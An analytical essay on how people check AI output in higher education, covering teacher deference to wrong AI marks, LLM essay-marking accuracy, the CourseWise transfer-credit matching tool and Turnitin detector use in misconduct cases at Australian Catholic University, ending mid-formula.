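FeedbackWriter's empty comment box means that teaching assistants have to choose whether to comment, but it does not seem to make them rewrite more. They wrote about 6,100 comments on nearly 25,000 criteria. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that fills the box with an AI comment, which is sent unless the teacher removes it. The 117 teachers, from schools and higher education, sent 78% of the comments unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited one. FeedbackWriter's assistants left a similar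 share of their inserted comments unedited.

Features that explain the AI's judgement protect less reliably against its errors. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked trained tutors and members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. On the items that the AI got wrong, the tutors were wrong 52% of the time without help and 66% of the time when they saw the AI's label. They were wrong 75% of the time when the AI's written reasoning was added to the label, and 65% of the time when highlights were added instead. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy overall. In FeedbackWriter, the drafted comment works partly like written reasoning, since it describes what the essay supposedly lacks. A safer version would show the highlights first and hide the AI's judgement and comment until the assistant had ticked the box.

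## Teachers asked to correct a wrong mark from an AI

Unlike the FeedbackWriter trial, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used planted errors. It asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a mark that was plainly wrong. When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it less fully if they believed an AI had given it than if they believed a colleague had. These were school teachers answering an online survey, so the result applies only partly to university marking.

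### Four versions of one task

Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject area, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the mark labelled each answer right or wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether they told teachers that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grading system, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh version four answers were right, so the work deserved 8, and in the lenient version only one was right, so it deserved 2.

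With the list, a teacher who knew no Ancient Greek could see that the 5 was wrong just by counting the right answers and doubling the total. The experiment therefore tested whether teachers would change a mark they could easily see was wrong, not whether they could find a mistake in a student's work, which is the harder part of checking a real mark.

After reading the exercise, each teacher gave their own mark. Goulas and colleagues measured its distance from the right one, which they call the grading fairness gap:

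fairness gap = | teacher's mark − fair mark |.

A teacher who raises the harsh 5 to 6 has a gap of |6 − 8| = 2. One who leaves it at 5 has a gap of 3, and one who gives 8 has a gap of 0.

| | Harsh: 5 for work worth 8 | Lenient: 5 for work worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 677 | 662 |
| Average gap, mark from a colleague | 1.39 | 1.94 |
| Average gap, mark from an AI | 1.59 | 1.82 |
| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

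### How large the effect was

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger under the AI label. This figure comes from a regression that estimated the difference at 0.302. The two averages differ by only 0.20, or 14% of 1.39.

The regression gives a larger figure because it corrects for chance differences between the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but one may still have more science teachers or more lenient markers. Comparing teachers of similar subjects in the same county raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.26. Also adjusting for age, education, experience and how leniently each teacher had marked an earlier exercise raises it to 0.30. The method is standard and the estimate is statistically significant, but its confidence interval includes 0.20. The safest conclusion is that the AI label added 0.2 to 0.3 points to the gap on a 10-point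 scale.

An average difference of 0.3 could arise if every teacher gave 0.3 points less under the AI label, or if one teacher in ten left the mark at 5 instead of raising it to 8 and the rest marked as they would have if the 5 had come from a colleague. The average doesn't show which happened, and the second case would be worse for the students concerned.

The suggested mark may also have mattered more than the label. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, the average gap was nearly half of the 3-point gap that would have remained if teachers had changed nothing. This looks like anchoring, but some teachers may have thought the one wrong answer deserved a heavier penalty. A group that saw no suggested mark would have helped to settle this, but the experiment had none.

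### Lenient marks

The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but the confidence interval is wide and includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analyse all the teachers together. The separate results give weaker evidence of this. If the two estimates are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

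The main finding depends on the contrast between harsh and lenient marks. Across both, the average gap was only about 0.04 points larger under the AI label. The trial's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a plan for 600 teachers in two groups and does not mention harsh and lenient marks. Part of the registration is private, so Goulas and Megalokonomou may still have planned the split in advance. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, omits the split and claims too much.

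Whichever label they saw, teachers' final marks were further from the correct mark when the original was too lenient than when it was too harsh. This is probably because many teachers dislike giving a 2. So although teachers corrected harsh marks less when they saw the AI label, weak work still received the less accurate final marks.

### Who deferred and why

The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49). The effect was smaller and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another may still be the same size in both, and Goulas and colleagues advise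 caution about these comparisons. Still, there is no sign that education or familiarity with technology makes teachers less susceptible to the effect.

The AI's wrong mark seemed to influence the teachers even though, on average, they disliked the idea of AI marking. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average rating was −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for whether it was ethically acceptable.

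To find out why teachers deferred, Goulas and colleagues asked them to rate the grader who had given the 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and how understandable the reasoning was. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each perception. For harsh marks, ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73%, and responsibility for 0.143, or 47%. These are not separate shares of the effect, and they add up to more than 100% because a teacher who thinks well of a grader in one respect tends to do so in others.

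Teachers also gave the ratings after they had marked the work, so one who had left the 5 unchanged might have rated the grader highly to justify leaving it. Goulas and colleagues therefore call this evidence suggestive. Their explanation that teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it competent has another problem. They report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for harsh marks too, although the difference was smaller than for lenient ones. If so, it is hard to see why a belief in the AI's greater ability would make teachers defer to it.

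Two later trials should help show how teachers respond to wrong AI marks. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to compare teachers who see no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with a short reason. Some of the AI marks would be right and others wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to give 3,000 teachers real handwritten work to mark, and to give some of those teachers an AI assistant designed to be harsh. Neither registration lists any results.

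### What carries over to university marking

Like the teachers who deferred most, nearly all university markers have a higher degree. They also often mark essays, where the criteria leave more room for interpretation, as they do in the humanities. But the Greek teachers had little at stake, because the survey took about seven minutes and the student was hypothetical, so nobody would appeal. A lecturer whose marks go to a second marker has more reason to check the software's mark, but also more reason to worry about overruling it.

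The largest difference is that teachers in the experiment had a list of right and wrong answers. A lecturer marking a 2,000-word essay has nothing comparable, so errors are harder to see and the lecturer is less certain of their own view. That uncertainty may lead the lecturer to rely more on the AI's mark or to read the essay more carefully. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but their experiment cannot show which is more likely.

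Several teachers commented that a fair mark can depend on things an AI would not know, such as a student's illness or lessons missed because the teacher was away. The exercise included no such information, so it left out one of the main reasons for having a person check the mark.

A university could run a better version itself. It could take old essays with agreed marks, attach AI marks that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong by a known amount, and mix these essays into the pile before marking begins. It would also need to give some markers the same essays with no AI mark. To make the planted errors realistic, the university would need to know what errors an AI makes when marking essays.

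### The errors that essay markers would have to catch

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. The Cambridge-led team had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark every assignment in March 2026. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate version for each model, and tested it on the other 608.

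British universities mark out of 100, and 70 or more earns a First, the highest class. The models were fairly accurate in the middle of the scale and much less accurate at the ends.

| Mark from the university | Average AI mark minus university mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

A lecturer using one of these models would therefore see marks that were too low for most of the best essays, and the Greek teachers deferred to the AI when its marks were too low. If an essay deserves 75 and the AI proposes 63, a lecturer who moves a third of the way towards the AI's mark gives 71, which is still a First. Moving halfway gives 69, and the student loses the First. For the weakest essays, the proposed mark would usually be too high, and the Greek teachers corrected that error least fully, whoever they thought had made it.

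Some of this pattern would also appear with a second human marker. An essay that gets 75 from one person has often had a little luck, so the next person will tend to give it a lower mark. In one study that Corsi and colleagues cite, pairs of examiners marked the same university exam answers without seeing each other's marks. The correlations between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. If both markers use the same spread of marks, two essays that are 10 points apart in the first person's marks will be, on average, 5 to 7 points apart in the second person's. In the AI's marks they were only 2.5 to 3 points apart. So unreliable human marking explains part of the error at the ends of the scale, but probably not all of it.

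An uncertain marker can sensibly avoid large errors by giving marks near the middle, which makes the habit hard to remove. Corsi and colleagues told the models to avoid bunching their marks, and no model became more accurate. They also stretched the AI's marks to match the spread of the human ones. This produced more Firsts and fails, but often for the wrong essays, and the average error was about a point larger than when they added a fixed number of points to every mark.

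A second AI would not be much of a check, because the models often err in the same direction. All three did so on 63% of the assignments, while Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the models' errors were independent. A lecturer who doubts a mark of 63 from Claude would therefore learn little about whether the essay deserved a First if GPT gave it 62.

The AI marks also depended more on style. Measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and length, along with the essay's university of origin, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Complex sentences were associated with higher AI marks but had no detectable link to human marks. A marker would need to look out for good arguments in plain prose, which the AI is likely to undervalue, and for elaborate essays with little content.

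The accuracy of AI marking differed greatly between universities. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the project's report from May 2026, found that the models' combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* attributed the gap to the range of grades at each university. A later analysis by Corsi and colleagues found that the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The models were less accurate on Manchester Metropolitan's essays even when compared with Cambridge essays that had similar marks, and the study could not establish why. Lecturers at Manchester Metropolitan would have had far more errors to catch than lecturers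 at Cambridge using the same software.

OpRaise suggests an arrangement like Virginia Tech's, in which a large difference between the AI's mark and a person's leads to a review. Many of these differences would come from excellent essays that the AI had marked too low. Reviewers would then face a harsh AI mark on good work, much as the Greek teachers did, and should know before reading the essay that the AI tends to undermark excellent work.

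### Other models and other kinds of work

A Cardiff-led team found an even narrower range of AI marks. For *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, published in August, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) gave 50 first-year bioscience essays to ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant. Their statistical model predicts that the AI would give about 66 to an essay that a human marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a human marked at 80. A lecturer could therefore learn almost nothing from the AI's marks about which of the two essays was better.

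Under most of the instructions that Kay and colleagues tried, the AI's average overall mark was within about 5 points of the human average, but its marks for single essays were up to 24 points too low or 21 too high. A department that checked only the class average could therefore conclude that the tool worked well. Showing the AI examples of human marks, with or without the markers' feedback, helped only a little. However, each essay had only one human mark, and ChatGPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared.

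Newer models may do better. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) compared AI marks with those of two examiners on English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The models agreed with an examiner more closely than the two examiners agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were among the most neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the harshest. The English results come from only eight questions, and a model can agree closely with examiners partly because it avoids extreme marks.

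The direction of the errors also varies with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 was too harsh on average with the psychology essays, but in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university exams, it was too generous by 0.68 marks on a 20-mark scale. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), which used students' software design diagrams, most models gave lower marks than teaching assistants did. A lecturer therefore cannot use one rule, such as "add a few points", for every assignment. The university would have to tell markers how its tool errs on each kind of work, and check again whenever the model changes.

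### When the AI is usually right

The Greek experiment measured only the harm from AI advice, because the suggested mark was always wrong. Advice that is usually right can improve decisions overall even if people follow some of its errors. Chen and colleagues' experiment on judging tutors' praise, in which the AI was right on 16 of every 20 items, shows both the benefit and the harm. Trained tutors judged 69.6% of items correctly alone and 70.3% with the AI's label. In a set of 20, tutors with the label judged about 0.7 more items correctly where the AI was right and about 0.6 fewer where it was wrong. Members of the public, who followed the AI more, improved from 71.4% to 74.2%. Both groups would have reached 80% by always accepting the AI's answer.

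A study of medical teachers also points to under-use. For *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* (2026), Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues built a tool on ChatGPT-4 that sorts exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. It uses Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from remembering a fact to creating something new. Medical schools care about this because an exam meant to test clinical reasoning may test only memory. Lopes and colleagues report that teachers classified questions more accurately with the tool.

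The evidence for this is thin. Lopes and colleagues recruited four professors but give separate results for only two. Working alone, one agreed with an expert on 18 of 40 questions and the other on 12 of 19. In the cases of disagreement, the first switched to the AI's answer 5 times and the second 4 times. If every switch was a correction, their agreement with the expert rose to 23 of 40 and 16 of 19, but the researchers do not report the final scores.

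The paper reports that teachers who overruled the AI were right only 29.4% of the time, and interprets this as overconfidence. The figure matches 5 cases out of 17, all from one professor. The paper also describes these as cases where the professor disagreed with the expert, whose answer was supposed to be the standard, so it is unclear how any of the five could be right.

The tool agreed with the experts on 95 of 100 test questions, but 81 of the 100 belonged to the category "apply", so a tool that always answered "apply" would have scored 81. The tool misclassified all four questions in the category "analyse", which is closest to the clinical reasoning that medical schools want to test. A teacher might be right to override the tool whenever a question seemed to need analysis, and a low overall success rate for overrides would not show this.

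### How students and staff see joint marking

A human check may not reassure the people affected by AI marking, though universities often present it as the way to make such marking acceptable. *Human-AI Decision-Making in Higher Education*, a University of Nottingham study by Houghton, Zhai and colleagues, surveyed 94 students and academic staff about admissions, timetabling, and the marking of multiple-choice exams and essays. Respondents rated AI as fairer than a human expert, even for the tasks that need human skills. They also raised the concern that students would feel "profoundly disrespected" if no person ever saw their written work.

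Joint decisions seemed to offer both advantages, so Houghton and colleagues asked 75 people about AI decisions that a human expert "tweaked", "reviewed" or "adjusted". Respondents generally expected such decisions to be less accurate, less trustworthy and less satisfying than those made by a person alone, and in some cases than those made by an AI alone. The short published account gives no scores and does not separate essay marking from the other tasks, so it does not show how people feel about joint marking.

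Houghton and colleagues suggest that respondents may not have understood how a person and an AI would work together. The survey's description may also have put them off, since "tweaked" implies somebody glancing at a finished decision. People might prefer an option the survey did not offer, in which a lecturer reads the essay and settles on a mark before seeing the AI's.

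## Transfer credit: from a list of course matches to one

Staff who decide on transfer credit can't easily form their own view before seeing the AI's, as a lecturer can when marking, because they first have to search a catalogue for a comparable course, and the AI takes over that search. CourseWise, a tool developed at the University of California, Berkeley, with data from the State University of New York (SUNY), used to suggest 10 to 12 possible matches for a course but now offers one main suggestion, which staff approve or deny. Its accuracy has improved greatly, but no published study appears to have tested whether staff decide better with one suggestion than with several.

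### How staff decide without AI

When a student transfers between American colleges, the new college decides whether each earlier course is similar enough to one of its own to count in its place. Staff or faculty compare the course's description, and often its syllabus, with their own courses. An approved match, called an articulation, usually covers later students too. If the college wrongly refuses a match for a statistics course, the student pays to learn the same material again, while a wrong approval may let a student start the next course without the statistics it requires.

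Staff cannot examine every possible pair of courses. *Advancing credit mobility through stakeholder-informed AI design and adoption* (Kwak, Adelkar and Pardos, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 63 million pairs between California's community colleges and the nine University of California campuses. Checking them at one minute each would take more than a million hours. Staff therefore look mostly at pairs that somebody has asked about. The 52 SUNY colleges in the study had 156,968 approved pairs for 120,749 transferable courses, or about 1.3 per course, although each course could have a match at any of 51 other colleges.

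Some colleges already handle these decisions in a program called the Transfer Evaluation System, which shows a reviewer a proposed match to approve or deny. *Transfer Evaluation System (TES)*, UW–Madison's guide for reviewers, says they can also ask for more information and tells them to note the right course when they deny a match. East Carolina University requires a written reason for every denial, according to its *Denying an Evaluation Task in TES*. It rules out some reasons but accepts others, such as a course falling short of a 70% similarity requirement.

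Such rules make it harder to refuse credit carelessly, but they also make approval the easier choice. If a tool only proposes matches, requiring a reason for every denial means requiring one for every override. McLaughlin and Spiess warn about this kind of pressure.

Faculty often make the final decision on transfer credit, and many know little about transfer. In *Faculty Characteristics and Views*, Logue, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,871 faculty at the City University of New York (CUNY). Those who mainly taught bachelor's students rated their confidence in their knowledge of transfer policies at 3.2 out of 7, yet 59% said faculty at their college should make the final decision on credit. They also tended to believe that students learn less in a community college course than in a bachelor's course with the same name. This may be true of some courses, but a reviewer who assumes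 it may refuse credit for a good course without reading the syllabus closely.

These faculty also get little feedback on past decisions. Only 35% said they typically knew which students in their classes had transferred from a community college, so the rest could hardly tell whether transfer students were well prepared.

MDRC's *Building Knowledge to Improve Transfer Student Outcomes*, which introduces a study of three Texas universities, notes that there is little research on how faculty judge particular courses. Kilgore and Brown (2025) report in *September 2025*, a research bulletin for registrars, that the study found considerable subjectivity, and that decisions could depend on how a course was delivered instead of what it covered.

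Some disagreements over transfer credit are about what a course should teach, and more information would not settle them. Texas A&M University, for example, requires a course on Texas government. In Government Technology's *University-Developed AI Tool Helps Simplify Transfer Process*, Isaiah Vance, who oversees advising there, says a course on Georgia's government could count, depending on whether a faculty member cares more about the details of Texas or about how state governments work in general.

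### How CourseWise finds a match

CourseWise represents each course as a long list of numbers, so that similar courses have similar numbers. A language model produces these numbers from the course's title and catalogue description. The most accurate version in the study by Kwak and colleagues adds numbers learned from the order in which students take courses. Two courses are probably alike if many students take the same courses before and after each of them. In AACRAO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, Zachary Pardos, who leads the Berkeley laboratory, compares this method to guessing a missing word from the rest of a sentence.

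Catalogue wording can cause the language model to group courses wrongly. At SUNY Cortland, the model grouped 11 internship courses from six subject areas because they all had "Internship" in the title and very short descriptions. Kwak and colleagues reduced this problem by adapting a machine translation method to treat each college as if it had its own language.

The method works like lining up two maps of the same town that have north in different directions. Landmarks that appear on both maps show how far to turn one of them, and after that any other building is easy to find. Here the landmarks are pairs of courses that SUNY has already approved. For a course at college i and its approved match at college j, the computer looks for values that make

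x(i) × M(i) × M(j)ᵀ ≈ x(j),

where x(i) and x(j) are the two courses' vectors. M(i) turns the first college's vectors to fit a map that all the colleges share, and M(j)ᵀ turns the result to fit the second college's own map. Once the computer has found an M for every college, it can place courses that have no approved match and look for their nearest neighbours.

A nearest-neighbour search always returns a course, even when a college teaches nothing equivalent. Kwak and colleagues therefore set a minimum similarity of 0.547, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Approved pairs averaged 0.869, and random pairs of courses at the same level averaged 0.321.

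This test is easier than the real task because a random pair might be accounting and ceramics, while the tool proposes the closest course it can find. If a college teaches Asian American history but not South Asian American history, its closest course could easily pass the minimum without being equivalent. The minimum should remove absurd matches, but nobody has shown how well it removes similar courses that aren't equivalent.

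*Reimagining Transfer with an AI-Powered Pilot* (Walden, 2025) describes a screen where staff can search for matches, look at the justification for an equivalence and see "articulated by" references to colleges that have accepted similar credit. A reviewer working alone would rarely know about those colleges' decisions, so in this respect the tool gives reviewers more evidence.

Other colleges' approvals are weaker evidence if the colleges copied each other. If one college read the syllabus and nine others followed its decision, their ten approvals amount to one opinion. A list of acceptances also leaves out refusals. A course that three colleges accepted and 20 refused would look the same as one that three accepted and nobody else considered, though the first should worry a reviewer more.

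### One suggestion or several

Vance recalled that early versions of CourseWise had matched physics with carpentry. Such a mistake is unlikely to mislead anyone, but it wastes time and can make staff distrust the good suggestions listed beside it. A single suggestion from a better model avoids much of this.

Kwak and colleagues measured accuracy on approved SUNY pairs they held back from training. They counted how often the approved course was the model's first suggestion and how often it was among the first five.

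| Model | Approved course came first | Approved course in first five |
|---|---|---|
| Best method from 2019 | 13.9% | 35.6% |
| Model used in the staff and faculty surveys | 41.3% | 71.3% |
| Best new model | 76.4% | 92.8% |

The reported 5.5-fold gain in accuracy is 76.4% divided by 13.9%, so it compares the new model with the 2019 method. The gain over the model that staff and faculty saw is a little under twofold. A slide in *Generative AI to Streamline Institutional and System Workflows* (Pardos and Borchers, 2026) gives the accuracy as 92%, which matches the figure for five suggestions. For a reviewer who sees only one suggestion, the relevant figure is 76%.

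Out of 1,000 courses with an approved match, the first suggestion is the approved one for 764. For another 164, the approved match is in second to fifth place, so a reviewer shown only one suggestion would not see it. The first suggestion may still be acceptable for some of these 164, since the test counts any course other than the approved one as wrong.

The time a single suggestion saves depends on what staff do when it is wrong. The table assumes, for illustration, that staff need one minute to check a suggestion and 20 minutes to search the catalogue if none is right. It also assumes that they read all five suggestions on a list and always recognise the right match.

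| Display | Suggestions checked | Catalogue searches | Total time for 1,000 courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 1,000 | 236 | 95 hours |
| Five suggestions | 5,000 | 72 | 107 hours |
| One, then four more if staff reject it | 1,944 | 72 | 56 hours |

Showing staff one suggested course match is only slightly quicker here than showing five, and it becomes slower if a search takes more than about 24 minutes. Showing one, then four more if staff reject it, is much quicker than either. But if staff tend to deny credit when the first suggestion is wrong, instead of searching, showing only one saves far more time because students can miss out on credit that a search would have found.

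A list also makes the reviewer compare courses to find the best fit, and the reviewer may notice that the second covers a topic missing from the first. A reviewer shown one course decides only whether it is good enough. If they approve a plausible but inferior match, they won't see the alternatives offered after a rejection. When no course is equivalent, however, a list can mislead the reviewer with several plausible wrong answers instead of one.

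A college could test which display is better by randomly assigning reviewers to see either one suggestion or five for the same set of courses. The set should include courses with no equivalent and courses where the first suggestion is wrong. A panel could read the syllabuses and decide the right answers in advance. The college could then compare how many errors each group made and how long the reviews took.

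Daniel Knox of the National Association of Higher Education Systems (NASH), a partner in the project, told Government Technology that testing on SUNY data had brought accuracy "on par with human mappings". The 76% figure cannot establish this alone, because it measures agreement with past human decisions. It would have to be compared with how often two independent reviewers choose the same course, which Kwak and colleagues do not report.

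### What staff and faculty accepted

The surveys tested a different model and display from the current ones. Kwak and colleagues showed 41 articulation staff and 19 SUNY faculty seven suggestions for each course, and asked them to pick a match or say that none fitted. The staff, who belonged to a New York association, each looked for Berkeley matches for ten courses from a Californian community college. The faculty each judged eight courses, with suggestions from their own institutions. Staff picked a match 63.25% of the time and faculty 59.21%, which gives the average adoption rate of 61.23%.

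Both groups complained that the model matched words instead of content. One staff member pointed out that "Topics in Algebra" and "Elements of Algebra" might be entirely different courses. Others rejected a match between a course on Asian American communities and one on South Asian American communities. A faculty member added that campuses use the same jargon differently. This person would not trust the AI's stated confidence, or a decision that a less experienced colleague based on it.

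Kwak and colleagues say that their new method addresses these complaints because it places courses in the same subject closer together in 45 of 46 subject categories. This helps with the internships at Cortland, but it does not show that the model can distinguish between two algebra courses. Both are mathematics courses, so better grouping by subject could even bring them closer together. A reviewer who reads the syllabuses may still find important information that the model lacks.

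The 61% is an adoption rate, so it doesn't show whether staff chose correctly, and nobody checked their choices against a right answer. The choices were also hypothetical, and staff were judging courses for a university where they did not work. Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might be stricter when real students are affected, and say they cannot tell whether this would outweigh the new model's greater accuracy.

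### The projected 12-fold rise

To estimate how many matches SUNY is missing, Kwak and colleagues took each course and found the most similar course at other SUNY colleges. They kept the pairs above the minimum similarity and removed those already approved. This left 2,787,526 new pairs, or about 23 per course. They then assumed that staff and faculty would accept these at the rate in the surveys:

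2,787,526 × 61.23% = 1,706,802 new matches

(156,968 + 1,706,802) / 156,968 = 11.9.

SUNY would therefore have almost 12 times as many approved pairs as it has now. Kwak and colleagues call this estimate conservative because the new model is more accurate than the one used in the surveys. But the 61% is the share of courses for which people accepted at least one of seven suggestions, and the projection applies that rate to single suggestions. The new model may make up for this, since its first suggestion is right slightly more often than the old model had a right answer among its first five.

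But that comparison only covers courses known to have a match, and many of the new pairs may involve courses that have none. The researchers had no record of refusals, so some of the new pairs may be ones that reviewers have already refused. The written reasons that East Carolina requires would help to remove such pairs and to train the model to recognise courses that nearly match but don't.

The projection is also a poor guide to how much the students who most need help would benefit. Only 324,431 of the new pairs, or 12%, run from a community college to a four-year college, the route that Kwak and colleagues present as crucial for social mobility. At the same acceptance rate, approved pairs on that route would rise from about 59,000 to 258,000, a little over fourfold. Many of the other pairs may never matter to a student, because few people take the course at one college and then transfer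 to the other.

Estimates of how much credit students lose also vary widely. Kwak and colleagues cite a national average loss of 43%, which Government Technology traces to students who transferred between 2004 and 2009. Kilgore and Brown report a CUNY study in which only 2.7% of credits stopped counting towards a degree because of transfer. The figures measure different things, and CUNY's rules make credits relatively easy to transfer. Still, a college should measure its own losses before expecting a large benefit from more matches.

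The 2.8 million pairs are therefore best seen as candidates for review. The tool finds possible matches that staff would never have looked for, but the new display narrows each decision to one match.

### Who checks the matches

Checking all the new pairs would take about 46,000 hours at a minute each. Kwak and colleagues suggest that a faculty committee could instead audit a sample of the tool's matches. A random sample of 1,000 would give a good estimate of the error rate but leave almost all the errors uncorrected. If 5% of the pairs were wrong, there would be about 139,000 errors. Faculty would use their discretion to set the minimum similarity for a match and choose which subjects to check closely, instead of judging individual courses. Courses that prepare students for a later one, such as calculus for engineers, would deserve more checking than free electives.

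HLC's *Accreditors Back Use of AI in Credit Transfer Evaluations* reports a joint statement by the American regional accrediting commissions, the bodies that check colleges' standards. The commissions say that using AI to evaluate credit "does not conflict with accreditation standards, policies or practices", and they support tools that are transparent, accountable and unbiased.

Registrars seem interested, but few had adopted the technology by 2025. In *AI-Supported Credit Mobility*, Kilgore and Boeding (2025) report that 94% of survey respondents saw potential in AI for this work (45% thought AI could improve the process and 49% thought it possible). Only 15% (17 of 114 institutions) said their institution used it. Just 6% of those invited took part, and they warn that the results are not representative.

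Three of these institutions said their AI recommended equivalences to a person, three said it decided them on its own, and two said it did both. Nine of the 11 users who rated the AI's effect on accuracy reported an improvement, but these were their own impressions. Seven of the ten who rated faculty engagement in credit decisions saw no change.

CourseWise has spread quickly. NASH (2025) lists public university systems in New York, Texas, Pennsylvania, Hawaii and Minnesota among its partners, with more than 120 campuses. Not all of them use it to make decisions yet. When Government Technology spoke to Vance, three of Texas A&M's 12 universities were only preparing to test it directly. Pardos also founded Equivalence Systems, the company behind the tool, which is another reason for an independent evaluation.

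AACRAO's *CourseWise* (2026), a notice for a webinar by the CourseWise team, promises much less administrative work and higher credit acceptance rates, but gives no figures. A higher acceptance rate helps students only if the extra approvals are right. In Community College Journal's *Overcoming transfer obstacles with AI* (2025), Pardos describes plans to track how often courses count towards degree requirements, how long students take to graduate and who benefits.

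He has also suggested showing faculty how students with transferred credit perform in their courses, so they can reconsider a match if necessary. This would give them the feedback most of the CUNY faculty lacked. If students who transferred credit for introductory statistics do about as well in the next course as similar students who took the introduction on campus, the match is probably sound, even if the catalogue descriptions look quite different.

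## AI-text detector scores in misconduct cases

Usually only the student knows how much of an essay an AI wrote, so many universities use AI-text detectors, programs that estimate how much of a text came from a language model. For the same reason, a university that decides a misconduct case wrongly rarely finds out. At Australian Catholic University (ACU), some students spent months responding to allegations based on a detector's percentage before the university cleared them.

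### Referrals at Australian Catholic University

ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said that ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. She would not say how many students the university had wrongly accused.

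These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. Half of the confirmed breaches did not involve AI, so ACU can have confirmed at most about 1,200 breaches, 600 of each kind. It dismissed another 1,500 referrals. That leaves at least about 3,300 that it neither confirmed nor dismissed, so either many cases ended in some other way or the documents do overstate the number about AI. A dismissal also does not prove that the student was innocent, so the rate of false accusations remains unknown.

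Accounts of the part that Turnitin's AI detector played in these cases also conflict. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, added the detector in 2023. Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which the detector's report was the only evidence. But emails and documents obtained by the broadcaster ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on the report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay had a score of 84%, asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Staff may have opened cases on the report alone and dismissed them after someone senior looked at them, but for the students the dismissals were far from immediate.

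Integrity officers emailed students to ask for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had ended. A nursing student had to explain in writing why the concern might have arisen. It took six months to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. These accounts come from a few students who spoke to a journalist and may not be typical. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely, expressed regret and said that the process had improved significantly.

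In May 2023, Australian Catholic University's *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* urged extreme caution with scores below 20% and advised staff to refer cases only when they had very strong independent evidence. Staff were therefore free to ignore a score and were instructed not to trust it alone. In practice, they had little time to look for other evidence, and students who complained were told that there were many referrals and too few people to handle them.

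On 12 March 2025, Australian Catholic University (ACU) announced a pilot in which staff would lose access to Turnitin's AI percentages from 17 March (*Turnitin AI Indicator tool*). According to CAQA's *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, the reasons included concerns about reliability, missed AI text and a lack of transparency for students. Bergin reports that ACU found the tool ineffective and had known of problems with it for more than a year.

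### What the percentage measures

According to Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection*, the score is the percentage of qualifying text, meaning long-form prose, that the company's model attributes to AI. A score of 84% therefore does not mean an 84% chance that the student cheated. Lists and tables may not count as qualifying text. Turnitin marks scores between 1% and 20% with an asterisk because false alarms are more common in that range.

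Australian Catholic University's first guide for staff, *Turnitin AI writing detection tool*, described the score as the proportion of the work that the tool had identified as AI-written "with 98 per cent confidence". A lecturer could easily misread this as meaning that only two accusations in 100 would be wrong. Even a very high score doesn't prove that AI wrote the work. If a detector mistakes one paragraph of a student's formal prose for AI text, it may make the same mistake with the others, since the same person wrote them all.

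The chance that a flagged essay is AI-written depends on how common AI-written essays are. Let p be their share of all essays, d the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of human essays that it wrongly flags. Then

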